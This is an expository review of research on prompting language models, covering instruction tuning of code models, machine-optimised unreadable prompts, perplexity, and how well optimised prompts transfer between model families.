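In *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven code models from two families, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. In completion tasks, the models continued a function from its signature and docstring. In infilling tasks, they received the code before and after a gap, with special markers to show its position, and had to write only the missing part. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models solved.

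| Model | Completion (BigCodeBench), base | Completion, tuned | Infilling (SAFIM), base | Infilling, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 39.7 | 46.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 54.6 | 59.9 | 69.7 | 57.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 38.5 | 41.1 | 60.3 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 47.0 | 49.4 | 64.3 | 11.0 |

All seven tuned models did better than their untuned versions at completion, though the DeepSeek gains on BigCodeBench were not statistically significant. A second benchmark, ClassEval, allowed a closer comparison because it tested two tasks on the same programs. All seven tuned models did better at writing a whole method from a description but worse at supplying one missing line. Chang and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models rely more on English guidance and less on the surrounding code.

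Much of the loss in infilling after tuning seems to come from models writing too much code. In a sample of failures on SAFIM, redundant code accounted for 10% of those by the base DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B and 58% of those by the tuned version. A tuned model may fill the gap correctly but keep writing past the end of it. The paper also reports large drops for the two smaller DeepSeek models on a third infilling test, HumanEval Infilling, but its task-by-task comparison shows their tuned versions ahead, so those figures are unreliable.

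Other model pairs show smaller effects. *CodeLSI* (2025) reports that Code Llama 13B averaged 30.6% on programming problems in several languages and its tuned version 32.0%. Babe and colleagues ran the students' docstrings on the open model StarCoderBase and its tuned version, StarChat-Alpha. Tuning made little difference with good descriptions. On first attempts that had worked with Codex, the base model succeeded 65.3% of the time and the tuned one 63.6%. Tuning helped slightly with poor descriptions, raising the success rate from 7.8% to 10.1% on first attempts that had failed with Codex.

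Tuning can also make a code model respond more strongly to a simple cue. *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) measured how strongly a tag naming a programming language shifted a model's predictions between Python and that language. Base models responded to the tag in every case, and their tuned versions responded more strongly in all 15 settings, by 12% on average. This measures a preference for one language's syntax, so it doesn't show that the resulting programs were better.

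How much tuning helps with docstrings depends on the tuning data. When Chang and colleagues tuned the base Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on two public datasets, its ClassEval completion score rose from 36% to 59%, but its BigCodeBench score fell from 40% to 28%. The developer's tuning had raised both scores.

### Pseudo-code in the training data

Few users want to write their requests as pseudo-code, so Kumar, Murthy and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2023 study, put the pseudo-code in the training data instead (*Training with Pseudo-Code for Instruction Following*, 2025). They fine-tuned six base models on ordinary instructions and responses, with a pseudo-code version of each instruction added. They report relative gains of 8% to 21% on instruction-following tests, while performance on mathematics and commonsense reasoning mostly stayed about the same or improved.

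This suggests that models can learn something useful from instructions broken into explicit steps, but it doesn't show that the steps have to look like code. A control group trained on equally detailed steps in English would test whether the code format itself helps.

### Code models as a separate family

General-purpose models now write most code, and developers train them on large amounts of it, so training on code no longer distinguishes one family of models from another. The distinction was already weak in 2023, when the training data for BLOOM, the "language" model in the pseudo-code comparison, included 13 programming languages.

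Specialized code models such as Qwen2.5-Coder still exist, and the way people prompt them differs most clearly for infilling. An editor that suggests code as a programmer types can send the text on both sides of the cursor without an instruction. The SAFIM results indicate that a base code model may be the better choice for this use. For a written request, whether a model is base or tuned now matters more to how a user should phrase the prompt than whether it is a code model or a general one. The large benefits of pseudo-code appeared in untuned models with at most seven billion parameters. Mishra and colleagues did not test larger models, and they note that better reasoning in such models might reduce the benefit.

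### Prompts that models write for code models

There is little direct evidence on whether code models follow model-written prompts as well as human-written ones. In the 2022 experiment, Codex wrote instructions that another model carried out. Recent tests of model-written guidance for coding agents used general, tuned models.

The nearest test has a code model describe its own program and then work from that description. *Reasoning Runtime Behavior of a Program with LLM* (2024) describes an earlier study that compared code written from a person's description with code written from the model's own summary. *InverseCoder* (2024) used a similar check. If *M*(*x*) is the program that a model writes for request *x*, and *D* is the same model's description of a program, the model is consistent when:

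*M*(*D*(*M*(*x*))) does the same thing as *M*(*x*)

InverseCoder, trained partly on instructions it wrote for existing code, was more consistent than the models its developers started from. But a consistent model can still be wrong, because code written from an accurate description of a faulty program will have the same fault. The consistency check also doesn't include descriptions written by other models, so it can't show whether a code model does better with its own wording.

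Tuned code models may follow model-written prompts well partly because of their tuning data. Chang and colleagues describe several widely used tuning datasets in which a language model wrote the instructions, either by expanding a few human examples or by working backwards from real code. A model tuned on such data has been trained on many more instructions from models than from people. To test whether this matters, researchers could give the base and tuned versions of one code model the same programming tasks, using docstrings that contain the same facts but were written by people and by several models.

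## Machine-found prompts that people cannot read

Nearly all the prompts so far were recognizable as English or code, whether a person or a model wrote them. A model wrote APE's "Let's work this out in a step by step way", for example, and it is perfectly clear. But a search that swaps one token at a time can return gibberish that works. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) found that "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect" gets the instruction-tuned model Vicuna to explain how stars form.

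When a request is clear, it is hard to tell whether a model responds to its meaning or to something else about the text. Strings like this one let researchers test the two separately.

### How AutoPrompt chooses tokens

Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *AutoPrompt* (2020) introduced a search that uses embeddings to improve a prompt of fixed length. The first tests used BERT and RoBERTa, untuned models that fill a gap in a text using the words on both sides. The search has six steps:

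1. Fill the prompt's slots, often five, with arbitrary tokens.
2. Run the model on a batch of examples and compute the log probability of the correct answers.
3. Pick a slot and compute the gradient *g*, which shows how that log probability would change if each number in the slot's embedding rose slightly.
4. Use the gradient to estimate the effect of every possible replacement token, and make a short list of the best.
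5. Run the model with each of these tokens on a second batch of examples, and keep the best one.
6. Repeat with other slots, perhaps 1,000 times in all.

For replacing token *t* with token *w*, whose embeddings are *e*(*t*) and *e*(*w*), the estimate in step 4 is:

estimated gain = (*e*(*w*) − *e*(*t*)) · *g*

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the current token's embedding were (0, 0) and the gradient were (2, −1). The word "film" at (1, 1) would have an estimated gain of 1, and an equals sign at (1, −2) a gain of 4. The equals sign would rank higher even if it made the sentence nonsensical, because the procedure does not reward grammar. These estimates are rough, so step 5 tests the candidates properly.

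### How RLPrompt learns tokens by reward

RLPrompt, which Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *RLPROMPT*, needs only the model's outputs, whereas AutoPrompt needs access to its internals. A small language model, distilGPT-2, generates a prompt one token at a time, and a second model uses the prompt on the task. Both models stay frozen, and the researchers train only a small layer added to distilGPT-2. During training, distilGPT-2 generates many prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusts the layer to make those with high rewards more likely. The researchers then keep the best prompt and discard the layer.

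For sorting texts into categories, the reward depends on this gap:

gap = P(correct label) − highest P(any other label)

The gap is positive when the model picks the right label. Deng and colleagues multiply positive gaps by a large number, so the writer earns more reward for getting each example right than for making one label very probable for every input.

With RoBERTa-large, five-token prompts trained on 16 examples per label averaged 75.8% accuracy on seven datasets, compared with 68.6% for human-written prompts and 56.7% for AutoPrompt's. A prompt for changing the sentiment of a review was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either".

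### Why soft prompts stay with one model

A third method uses a soft prompt, which is a list of vectors that the model receives in place of token embeddings. Training adjusts these vectors directly, and they need not match any token, so a soft prompt isn't really text.

This freedom improves accuracy on the model used to find the prompt. *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?* (Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues, 2023) tested 15 models on completing facts, such as where Dante was born. Soft prompts averaged 43% accuracy, AutoPrompt's strings 33% and human-written prompts 22%.

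But a soft prompt trained on one model can't simply be moved to another. The other model's embeddings may have a different number of dimensions, and even if they don't, the same vector can mean something else. For example, suppose we rotate all of a model's embeddings by *R* and add a step that reverses the rotation before the rest of the network. The model treats text exactly as before, because each token's embedding *e* reaches the rest of the network as *R*⁻¹*Re* = *e*. However, a soft prompt vector *v* trained before the change now arrives as *R*⁻¹*v*, a different vector. Replacing each vector with the nearest token doesn't solve the problem, because effective soft prompts can lie close to almost any text.

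A string of tokens avoids this, since each model looks up its own embeddings for the same characters. But AutoPrompt sometimes joins fragments into non-words such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split into different tokens.

### Transfers between untuned models

Deng and colleagues moved two-token prompts for judging film reviews between seven versions of RoBERTa and GPT-2. The table gives the accuracy for four of those models.

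| Prompt found on | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | **88.2** | 89.9 | 75.4 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | **90.7** | 75.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 80.9 | 86.7 | **80.5** | 83.8 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.0 | 87.8 | 69.6 | **88.1** |

Prompts from RoBERTa-base worked well on the larger RoBERTa, with a transfer gap of −0.8 points and a gain of 7.1 points over a human-written prompt. Prompts from GPT-2 large transferred much worse to GPT-2 small, with a gap of −10.9 points. Deng and colleagues conclude that prompts transfer better from small models to large ones, and suggest searching for prompts on a small model to save compute. This does not always work, since prompts from the smallest RoBERTa scored 59.8% on GPT-2 large, 28 points below GPT-2 large's own prompts.

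Rakotonirina and colleagues found larger losses on the fact-completion task, where a prompt must convey a specific relation, such as place of birth. They then changed AutoPrompt so that one model proposed candidate tokens and another chose among them. The best pair used BERT-base to propose tokens and T5-large to choose them. The table shows average accuracy on the 13 models outside this pair.

| Source of the prompts | Average accuracy on the 13 other models |
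|---|---|
| T5-large alone | 16.9% |
| People | 20.5% |
| BERT-base alone | 24.7% |
| BERT-base proposes, T5-large selects | 27.4% |
| Each tested model itself | 30.7% |

Prompts found by searching on the tested model itself scored about 10 points higher than human prompts. Prompts found using BERT-base alone achieved two-fifths of that gain, and those found using BERT-base and a second model together achieved two-thirds. Using a second model to help select a prompt can therefore make the prompt less specific to the first.

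The gain was not consistent across pairs, though. Pairing BERT-base with GPT-2 medium barely helped, and pairing T5-large with GPT-2 medium did worse than T5-large alone. Accuracy was also low throughout. Always giving the most common answer for each kind of fact would score 26.9%, almost as much as the best pair's prompts, although that strategy requires knowing the most common answers in advance.

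### Garbled twins of ordinary requests

The early tests mostly required a single word from small, untuned models. Melamed and colleagues looked for strings that could replace a whole request to a chat model. They collected 100 answers, *d*₁ to *d*₁₀₀, that Vicuna-7B gave to one request, then searched for the prompt *p* that made those answers most probable:

*p* = arg max Σ log P(*d*ᵢ | *p*)

This also minimizes an estimate of the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's answers to *p* differ in distribution from its answers to the original request. The search uses gradients to swap one token at a time, much as AutoPrompt does. It starts from GPT-4's readable guess at the request, based on the answers.

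For "Describe the star formation process", GPT-4 guessed "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. The garbled string about stars had a divergence of 4.4. Across 100 requests, the final string was closer to the original than GPT-4's guess in 92% of cases. When the search began with arbitrary tokens instead, the figure was only 54%.

The researchers then gave the 100 strings to other models, and GPT-4 judged how well each response answered the original request. The table gives results for six of the 14 models.

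| Model | Top rating | Lowest rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75 | 17 |
| Vicuna-7B (used for the search) | 71 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 63 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 62 | 31 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54 | 38 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36 | 59 |

Over half the strings got the top rating on every model except Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini Pro even did slightly better than Vicuna itself.

But many of the strings are only partly unreadable. The string for "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil" and "ways", so a person could probably guess the request. Such leftovers are likely because the search started from GPT-4's readable version. The test didn't compare the strings with a plain list of keywords, so it doesn't show how much the gibberish contributed.

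Model size also had the opposite effect to the one Deng and colleagues found. In the Pythia family of untuned models, strings transferred well from larger models to smaller ones, but less well in the other direction. The two results don't directly conflict, because one concerns accuracy on a task and the other concerns how closely a string reproduces another prompt's effect.

### Keywords and what the search adds

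Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, included the missing comparison. They garbled short passages and then asked readable questions about them. To garble a passage, they shuffled its words, inserted exclamation marks, and then searched for token swaps that made two models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, more likely to reconstruct the original. Five other tuned models, including GPT-4o, answered the questions with these average scores.

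| Passages | Original text | Shuffled words | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented people and things | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Simple arithmetic problems | 88% | 27% | 54% |

On models not used in the search, the prompts it found scored about twice as high on arithmetic as prompts that were only shuffled. Keywords therefore explain only part of the transfer. They are still essential, since Duan and colleagues got much worse results when they excluded the original words from the search.

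Models without instruction tuning could also use the garbled passages. With eight ordinary demonstrations in the prompt, base Llama-3-8B solved 42% of the garbled arithmetic problems, compared with 87% of the originals, and base Mistral-7B solved 38%, compared with 71%.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) studied what the individual tokens in these prompts do. They found 208 ten-token strings that each made the untuned Pythia-6.9B produce exactly the same continuation as a natural passage, then deleted, replaced and shuffled the tokens.

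In 73% of the strings, at least one token could be deleted without changing the output. Some of the remaining tokens were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace, and others were keywords, which only a few related tokens could replace. The last token mattered most, and it usually led naturally into the continuation. For example, one string contained "autoimmune" and "antibodies" and ended with "they", and the model continued "attack the body's own tissues."

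Changing a word in one of these prompts sometimes changed the output in a predictable way. When the researchers replaced "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one string, the continuation changed from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. Shuffling the tokens nearly always destroyed the effect.

The researchers could also delete much of a natural passage, 61% of its tokens on average, without changing the model's continuation. This makes the machine-found strings seem less unusual. But the natural passages averaged 39 tokens, so they had more room for redundancy than the ten-token strings.

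### Activity inside the model

Two prompts can produce the same answer through different internal processing. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared human prompts, AutoPrompt strings and soft prompts on two sizes of the base model OPT. They recorded which units in the network each prompt activated and scored how much these overlapped between prompts, from 0 to 100.

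Overlaps were between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. The units typical of human prompts responded mostly to ordinary words, while many of the units typical of machine-found prompts responded to code fragments, punctuation or unusual characters. Human prompts that produced similar activity usually produced similar answers, but between human and machine-found prompts, similarity in activity was almost unrelated to similarity in answers.

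Kervadec and colleagues suggest that models develop a separate pathway for unnatural text as a side effect of training. Training seems necessary, because AutoPrompt found almost no working prompts for copies of the model with random weights. But different activity alone is weak evidence for a separate pathway, because strings with different tokens will activate different units anyway. The gap between prompt types was also smaller in the larger model.

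Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) later tested the idea more directly in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They searched for garbled equivalents of natural prompts on 17 base and tuned models. A simple classifier could distinguish the two kinds of prompt using a small part of a model's internal activity. The researchers then switched off the features that best separated them. If garbled prompts relied on their own pathway, this should have harmed them more than natural prompts, but in most layers it affected both about equally. The models may therefore not process garbled prompts through a separate pathway, even though their internal activity differs.

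### Perplexity as a guide to prompt quality

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. For a text of *n* tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/*n*) Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

A perplexity of 400 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among 400 equally likely tokens. If models work best with familiar text, prompts with low perplexity should work better. Kervadec and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Gonen and colleagues that found this pattern among handwritten prompts.

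The pattern does not hold for machine-found strings. On the larger OPT model, human prompts had an average perplexity of about 400 and an accuracy of 28.8%, while AutoPrompt's strings had a perplexity of about 30,300 and an accuracy of 46.1%. In a task that involved changing the sentiment of reviews, Deng and colleagues also tried restricting RLPrompt to fluent text. This cut perplexity from about 254,000 to 82, but the rewritten reviews kept much less of their original content, and the overall score fell.

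There is a simple mathematical reason to expect this. Readable prompts are a small subset of all possible strings, so:

best score among all strings ≥ best score among readable strings

OPT's vocabulary of 50,265 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings, few of which make sense. A perfect search over all of them would do at least as well as one limited to readable text. But because a real search tests only a tiny fraction of the strings, it can do worse, so the unrestricted searches' strong results are still notable.

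Perplexity can also vary too little to rank readable prompts. *The language of prompting* compared 20 kinds of wording, differing in tense, mood and word choice, in prompts for judging film reviews. For LLaMA 30B, average perplexity ranged only from 12.94 to 13.01, probably because the reviews were much longer than the prompts and largely determined the average. Perplexity may help to choose between short handwritten prompts, but testing them on real examples is a better guide.

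### Understanding and quirks

Models seem to pick up meaning from individual words and short sequences, even when the whole prompt makes no sense to a person. That would explain the change from Arizona to Canada and the importance of keywords. If models instead responded to a text's meaning as a human reader would, a clear request should work better than a garbled one, but the results on OPT and RoBERTa contradict this.

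Many of the strings also work on other models, including models from other companies, which is evidence against the rival explanation that they exploit quirks of one model. But models may share some quirks, since different developers train on overlapping web data, and the Llama 2 chat models on which Vicuna's strings did well have the same base model as Vicuna. The strings also lose some of their effect on other models, which suggests that part of each string's effect is specific to one model.

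In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched for prompts in readable English that had nothing to do with the task. A model wrote 24 candidates about unrelated personas, rituals or styles, and a filter rejected any that used words from a forbidden list, such as "calculate" for mathematics. The researchers kept the best five, had the model vary them and repeated this for three rounds.

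On seven benchmarks, the tuned model Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with these irrelevant prompts, 68.0% with prompts from an optimizer that was given the task, and 60.1% with the best of seven standard prompting methods. On the two smallest models, the best standard method did slightly better than the irrelevant prompts.

The prompts were partly relevant, because they also told the model to answer the question directly. With a standard step-by-step prompt, Qwen3.5-27B solved only 33% of a set of mathematics problems, which is surprisingly low for such a model. Perhaps long answers ran into a length limit or the software failed to read them. If so, a prompt that made answers shorter or tidier would have helped, whatever its subject.

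Batorski and colleagues also tried gibberish that kept only enough English to set the answer format. In these tests, gibberish could improve general performance but was a poor way to convey a specific request. Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on hard science questions with gibberish and 54.4% with readable irrelevant prompts. When the goal was to make the model always choose option A, it did so 99.7% of the time with readable prompts on themes of coming first, 92.2% with a direct order and only 56.7% with gibberish.

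They report that their irrelevant prompts transfer poorly, but the prompts transferred worse to new tasks than to new models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a small Llama model scored 36.5% with a prompt selected for OLMo-3-7B and 38.7% with its own. The smallest Qwen model scored 37.8% with OLMo's prompt and 53.2% with its own. On medical questions, both models scored within about two percentage points of their own results when given OLMo's prompt. But OLMo's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 89.7% to 14.2% when it was given a prompt selected for multiple-choice medical questions, possibly because that prompt led it to answer with a letter.

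## Moving prompts between instruction-tuned model families

Most people who move prompts are moving ordinary instructions from one assistant model to another. A company may have hundreds of prompts to carry over when it switches to a newer model, a cheaper one, or an open one that it can run on its own computers. Some researchers find that a prompt tuned for one model rarely suits another, while others find that it usually helps the second model too.

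Much of the disagreement comes from comparing against different baselines. A prompt moved to a new model can do worse than the best prompt for that model, which is a negative transfer gap, and still do better than a plain default.

### Falling short of the recipient's own best prompt

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, make the strongest case that prompts don't carry over between models. They searched for the best prompt for each model with an optimizer that tests a prompt on sample problems. When the model fails a problem, GPT-5 analyzes the failure and rewrites the prompt. They then gave each model the prompts optimized for the others.

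HumanEval is a set of 164 programming problems first used to test Codex. On it, Llama-3.1-70B scored 68.70% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.47% with its own, a transfer gap of −10.77 points, or about 18 problems. GPT-5 scored 96.95% with Llama's prompt and 99.39% with its own, a gap of −2.44 points, or four problems.

Wang and colleagues attribute such losses to differences in training data, tokens, human feedback and chat templates. Llama 3, for example, has a special role for tool calls that GPT models lack. This explanation is plausible, but they did not vary any of these factors separately.

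Negative gaps are also to be expected from the design, because the search picks each model's own prompt based on how well it scores on that model. For HumanEval, the search seems to have used 50 problems from the benchmark itself, which would give the model's own prompt a further advantage.

Six of the paper's seven authors list an affiliation with Accenture, a consulting company, and the paper proposes a solution to the problem it describes, so it is worth checking how large the problem is.

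### The same score for three prompts

In the paper, Llama scored the same 68.70% with GPT-5's prompt, GPT-4o's prompt and the default prompt, which people wrote for coding tasks in general.

Wang and colleagues mention that the GPT-4o prompt in their main coding tests can also be viewed as a default prompt, so the two labels probably refer to the same text. The same applies to the paper's opening example, in which o3 scores 92.27% with GPT-4o's prompt, which is the default, and 98.37% with its own. The six-point difference therefore measures how much o3 gains from a prompt search, and is little evidence of how well a prompt tuned for GPT-4o would work on o3.

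The match with GPT-5's best prompt is harder to explain. The scores are averages over three runs, so 68.70% corresponds to 338 successes in 492 attempts. Two different prompts are unlikely to produce the same total by chance. Someone may have copied the wrong number into the figure, or GPT-5's "best" prompt may have been the default. The optimizer rewrites a prompt only after a failure, and GPT-5 may have solved all 50 sample problems at the first attempt.

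If that is what happened, the 10.77 points measure how much Llama gains from its own prompt search. The reverse result would then be more worrying than it looks, because GPT-5 would have performed slightly worse with Llama's optimized prompt than with the default one.

Wang and colleagues also moved optimized prompts between larger and smaller models of the same family, such as Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. They report relative losses of up to 50–70% on xCodeEval, a set of 106 harder programming problems. But relative losses can exaggerate small differences. Llama-3.1-8B solved only seven of these problems (6.6%) with the default prompt, so losing half its score could mean failing only a few more.

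### The same study measured against a default

Other experiments in the paper did move a tuned prompt to a new model, and also include the default prompt's score. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to fix 500 real problems in software projects. In TravelPlanner, it has to produce 180 travel plans that meet a list of constraints, either with all the necessary information supplied or after gathering it first. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, and its last column gives results after GPT-5 adapted the prompt to the new model.

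| Task and recipient | Source of the tuned prompt | Default prompt | Moved unchanged | Adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, o3 | o4-mini | 32.0 | 33.4 | 46.0 |
| SWE-bench, Llama-3.1-70B | o4-mini | 6.6 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| TravelPlanner, information supplied, o3 | GPT-4o | 1.67 | 3.33 | 7.22 |
| TravelPlanner, information supplied, Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | 0.56 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| TravelPlanner, agent gathers information, o3 | GPT-4o | 1.67 | 0.56 | 2.22 |

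The moved prompt beat the default in four of the five rows, so the transfers mostly succeeded by that measure. But the gains are tiny. On SWE-bench, o3 solved seven more tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance, and the TravelPlanner differences are only two or three tasks out of 180.

The gap between the moved and adapted prompts on o3 is much clearer, with the adapted prompt scoring 12.6 points higher on SWE-bench. The adapted prompt may not be the best possible one, so the true transfer gap is probably at least that large. A company that reused o4-mini's prompt on o3 would have lost nothing compared with the default but missed a large improvement.

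Wang and colleagues report the improvement from 33.4 to 46.0 as 27.39%, which is the gain of 12.6 divided by the new score. Their formula divides by the old score, which gives 37.7%.

A moved prompt can also improve one result and worsen another. With GPT-4o's TravelPlanner prompt, o3 produced more plans that met every constraint, but the share of requests for which it delivered any plan fell from 93% to 53%. With the adapted prompt, it delivered a plan every time.

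### Translating a prompt for another model

The adaptation method, PromptBridge, tries to learn how good prompts for one model differ from good prompts for another. It has three steps:

1. Search for the best prompt for the old model and the best for the new model on each of 54 practice coding tasks.
2. Have GPT-5 read the pairs of prompts and summarize how they typically differ.
3. For a new task, give GPT-5 the old prompt, the summary and the name of the new model, and ask it to rewrite the prompt.

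The third step doesn't require any test results from the new model on the new task, so users can adapt many prompts after one round of practice searches.

OpenAI offers a tool for improving old prompts and migrating them to its newer models. For the coding benchmarks, Wang and colleagues approximated this tool by giving GPT-5 the new model's name and asking it to improve the prompt, without a summary. The table compares the two approaches by average accuracy on five coding benchmarks. The unchanged prompt probably served as the default.

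| Recipient | Unchanged prompt | GPT-5 rewrites it | GPT-5 rewrites it using the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 63.5 | 62.7 | 69.0 |
| o4-mini | 65.1 | 67.8 | 70.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37.2 | 40.6 | 42.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6 | 38.9 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.5 | 30.2 | 29.8 |
| Gemma3-27B | 44.1 | 44.8 | 45.0 |

The summary helped most on o3. On the two Llama models, a plain rewrite produced most of the gain, and on Gemma neither made much difference. But a plain rewrite was less dependable. On one benchmark of competition problems, it lowered o3's accuracy from 48.6% to 31.9%.

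The summaries may not describe differences between models. The prompt adapted for o3 tells the model to use exact function names and type hints, pay attention to edge cases and reply only with code. The prompt mentions o3 by name, but most of its instructions would be reasonable for any model. Giving o3 the prompt adapted for Llama would be a useful control. If that prompt worked equally well, the method would be improving prompts in general rather than translating them.

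The quality of the rewriting model also matters. When Qwen3-32B wrote both the summary and the new prompt, Llama-3.1-70B's HumanEval score fell from 68.7% to 51.2%.

### Two tests against a default with different results

Some disagreement remains even when prompts are measured by their gain over the default. In their chess experiments, Lesort and colleagues took the best optimized prompt from each of seven models and tried it on the seven other models in the study. The receiving model did better than with the default prompt in 31 of the 49 pairs, worse in 16 and the same in two. If the 47 changes had been independent coin flips, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Because each prompt appears in seven pairs, the changes were not independent, which weakens the evidence for a general benefit.

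The results also depended heavily on which prompt was moved. The prompt tuned for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a weak player that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, raised the scores of all seven other models, by between 0.18 points (one puzzle) and 3.10 points.

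Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) got a less encouraging result in *Surrogate Fidelity*, which mainly studies whether researchers can use an open model to explain a closed one's behaviour. They optimized a system prompt for each of 11 models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families, then swapped the prompts among the models. They used GEPA, in which a model reads feedback on failed attempts and rewrites the prompt. The task was to decide whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. On average, a prompt optimized for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4 points compared with the default.

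Most of the moved prompts made little difference. On average, the recipient gave the same answer as with its default prompt 90.4% of the time. With 400 questions and so few changed answers, a one- or two-point difference for a single pair of models could be chance. The average over all pairs is more informative, and it shows no sign of a general benefit.

The quality of the prompts may partly explain the difference between the two studies. Lesort and colleagues ran up to six optimizers three times each and moved the highest-scoring prompt. Chlenski and colleagues ran GEPA for 20 steps per model, with 20 examples per step. The default chess prompt was also deliberately minimal, which left more room for general advice to help.

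Chlenski and colleagues generally read a model's answer from its next-token probabilities, before it writes anything. If they did so here too, a prompt that encouraged careful reasoning had little chance to help. In the chess study, by contrast, some models wrote thousands of tokens before choosing a move.

According to Lesort and colleagues, GEPA's developers found that prompts optimized on a small model could beat those that other optimizers had found directly on a larger one. This happened only occasionally in the chess tests. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 17.6% of puzzles with Jev's prompt, compared with an average of 16.3% with the best optimizer run on DeepSeek itself and 14.5% with the default prompt. This positive transfer gap means the searches on DeepSeek had missed a better prompt.

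### Whether the same prompt changes models in the same way

Large changes can cancel out in an average, so Chlenski and colleagues also looked at individual questions. They gave all 11 models the same ten alternative system prompts and measured how far each prompt shifted a model's preference between answers. They then compared pairs of models' shifts using *r*², which is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one model's shifts from the other's and 0 if it doesn't predict them at all.

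The changes a prompt made to one model's answers barely predicted the changes it made to another's, with an average *r*² of only 0.09. But the models' answers as a whole became more alike. The average *r*² between their preferences rose from 0.39 with the default prompt to 0.48 with the alternative prompts. It rose just as much when each model had its own optimized prompt, so the models did not need to share a prompt to become more alike.

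Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether a moved prompt pulls the recipient towards the answers of the model it came from. For each question, *d* is the source model's preference with the default prompt, *r* is the recipient's, and *r*′ is the recipient's preference with the moved prompt:

pull = correlation between (*d* − *r*) and (*r*′ − *r*)

A positive value means that the recipient tended to move towards the source model. The average was 0.71 for Qwen-14B, 0.43 for GPT-4.1 and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama-8B. Chlenski and colleagues interpret the value as a measure of how easily prompts can steer one model towards another's behaviour.

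Because *r* is subtracted on both sides, the correlation can be positive even if the source model has no influence. Suppose a new prompt only makes the recipient less confident about everything. Both differences would then tend to be negative where *r* was high and positive where it was low. Comparing the result with the pull towards unrelated models would show how much of the correlation is due to the source model.

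### PMPO's claim about source models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *PMPO* that prompts consistently perform best on the model used to find them. Their optimizer scores a prompt by the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, which doesn't require generating full answers. They tested the claim on Navigate, a task in which the model decides whether a list of movements leads back to the starting point. The table shows accuracy, with each model's own prompt in bold.

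| Executing model | Qwen2.5-0.5B's prompt | DeepSeek-1.5B's | Llama-3.1-8B's | Qwen2.5-14B's | Qwen2.5-32B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | **58.0** | 56.8 | 46.4 | 50.0 | 58.0 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 61.2 | **77.2** | 70.0 | 64.0 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8 | 79.2 | **80.0** | 85.2 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 94.8 | 89.6 | **96.0** | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.2 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 97.2 | **98.0** |

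Llama is a clear exception. It scored 80.0% with its own prompt, but 85.2% and 86.0% with prompts found on the two larger Qwen models. Qwen2.5-0.5B did equally well with its own prompt and the 32B model's. On the two largest models, each model's own prompt leads by less than one point, or one to two questions out of 250.

The table doesn't show that a model's own prompt is consistently the best. Only DeepSeek-1.5B gives that claim much support, with its own prompt beating the next best by seven points. Llama scores five or six points higher with the Qwen prompts, but on a test this small that difference could be chance.

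Zhao and colleagues also gave prompts found on Qwen2.5-32B to GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o, and all three models improved on Navigate. The researchers take this as evidence of strong transfer, although they also describe prompts as closely tied to the model that produced them. Both claims can be true because the first is about gain over a baseline and the second is about the transfer gap.

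### Prompts cut down for one model

A search can also make a prompt shorter. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a prompt that used a worked example to show how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. Their software repeatedly deleted parts of the example and kept a deletion only if the model still gave the same answers to two test inquiries. On average, it removed 65% of the characters.

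They shortened prompts for six models from four families, then gave each model's shortened prompts to the other five models. The table shows the results at two temperatures.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with usable output | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Average match in those pairs | 78% | 75% |
| Average match if failed pairs count as zero | 57% | 70% |

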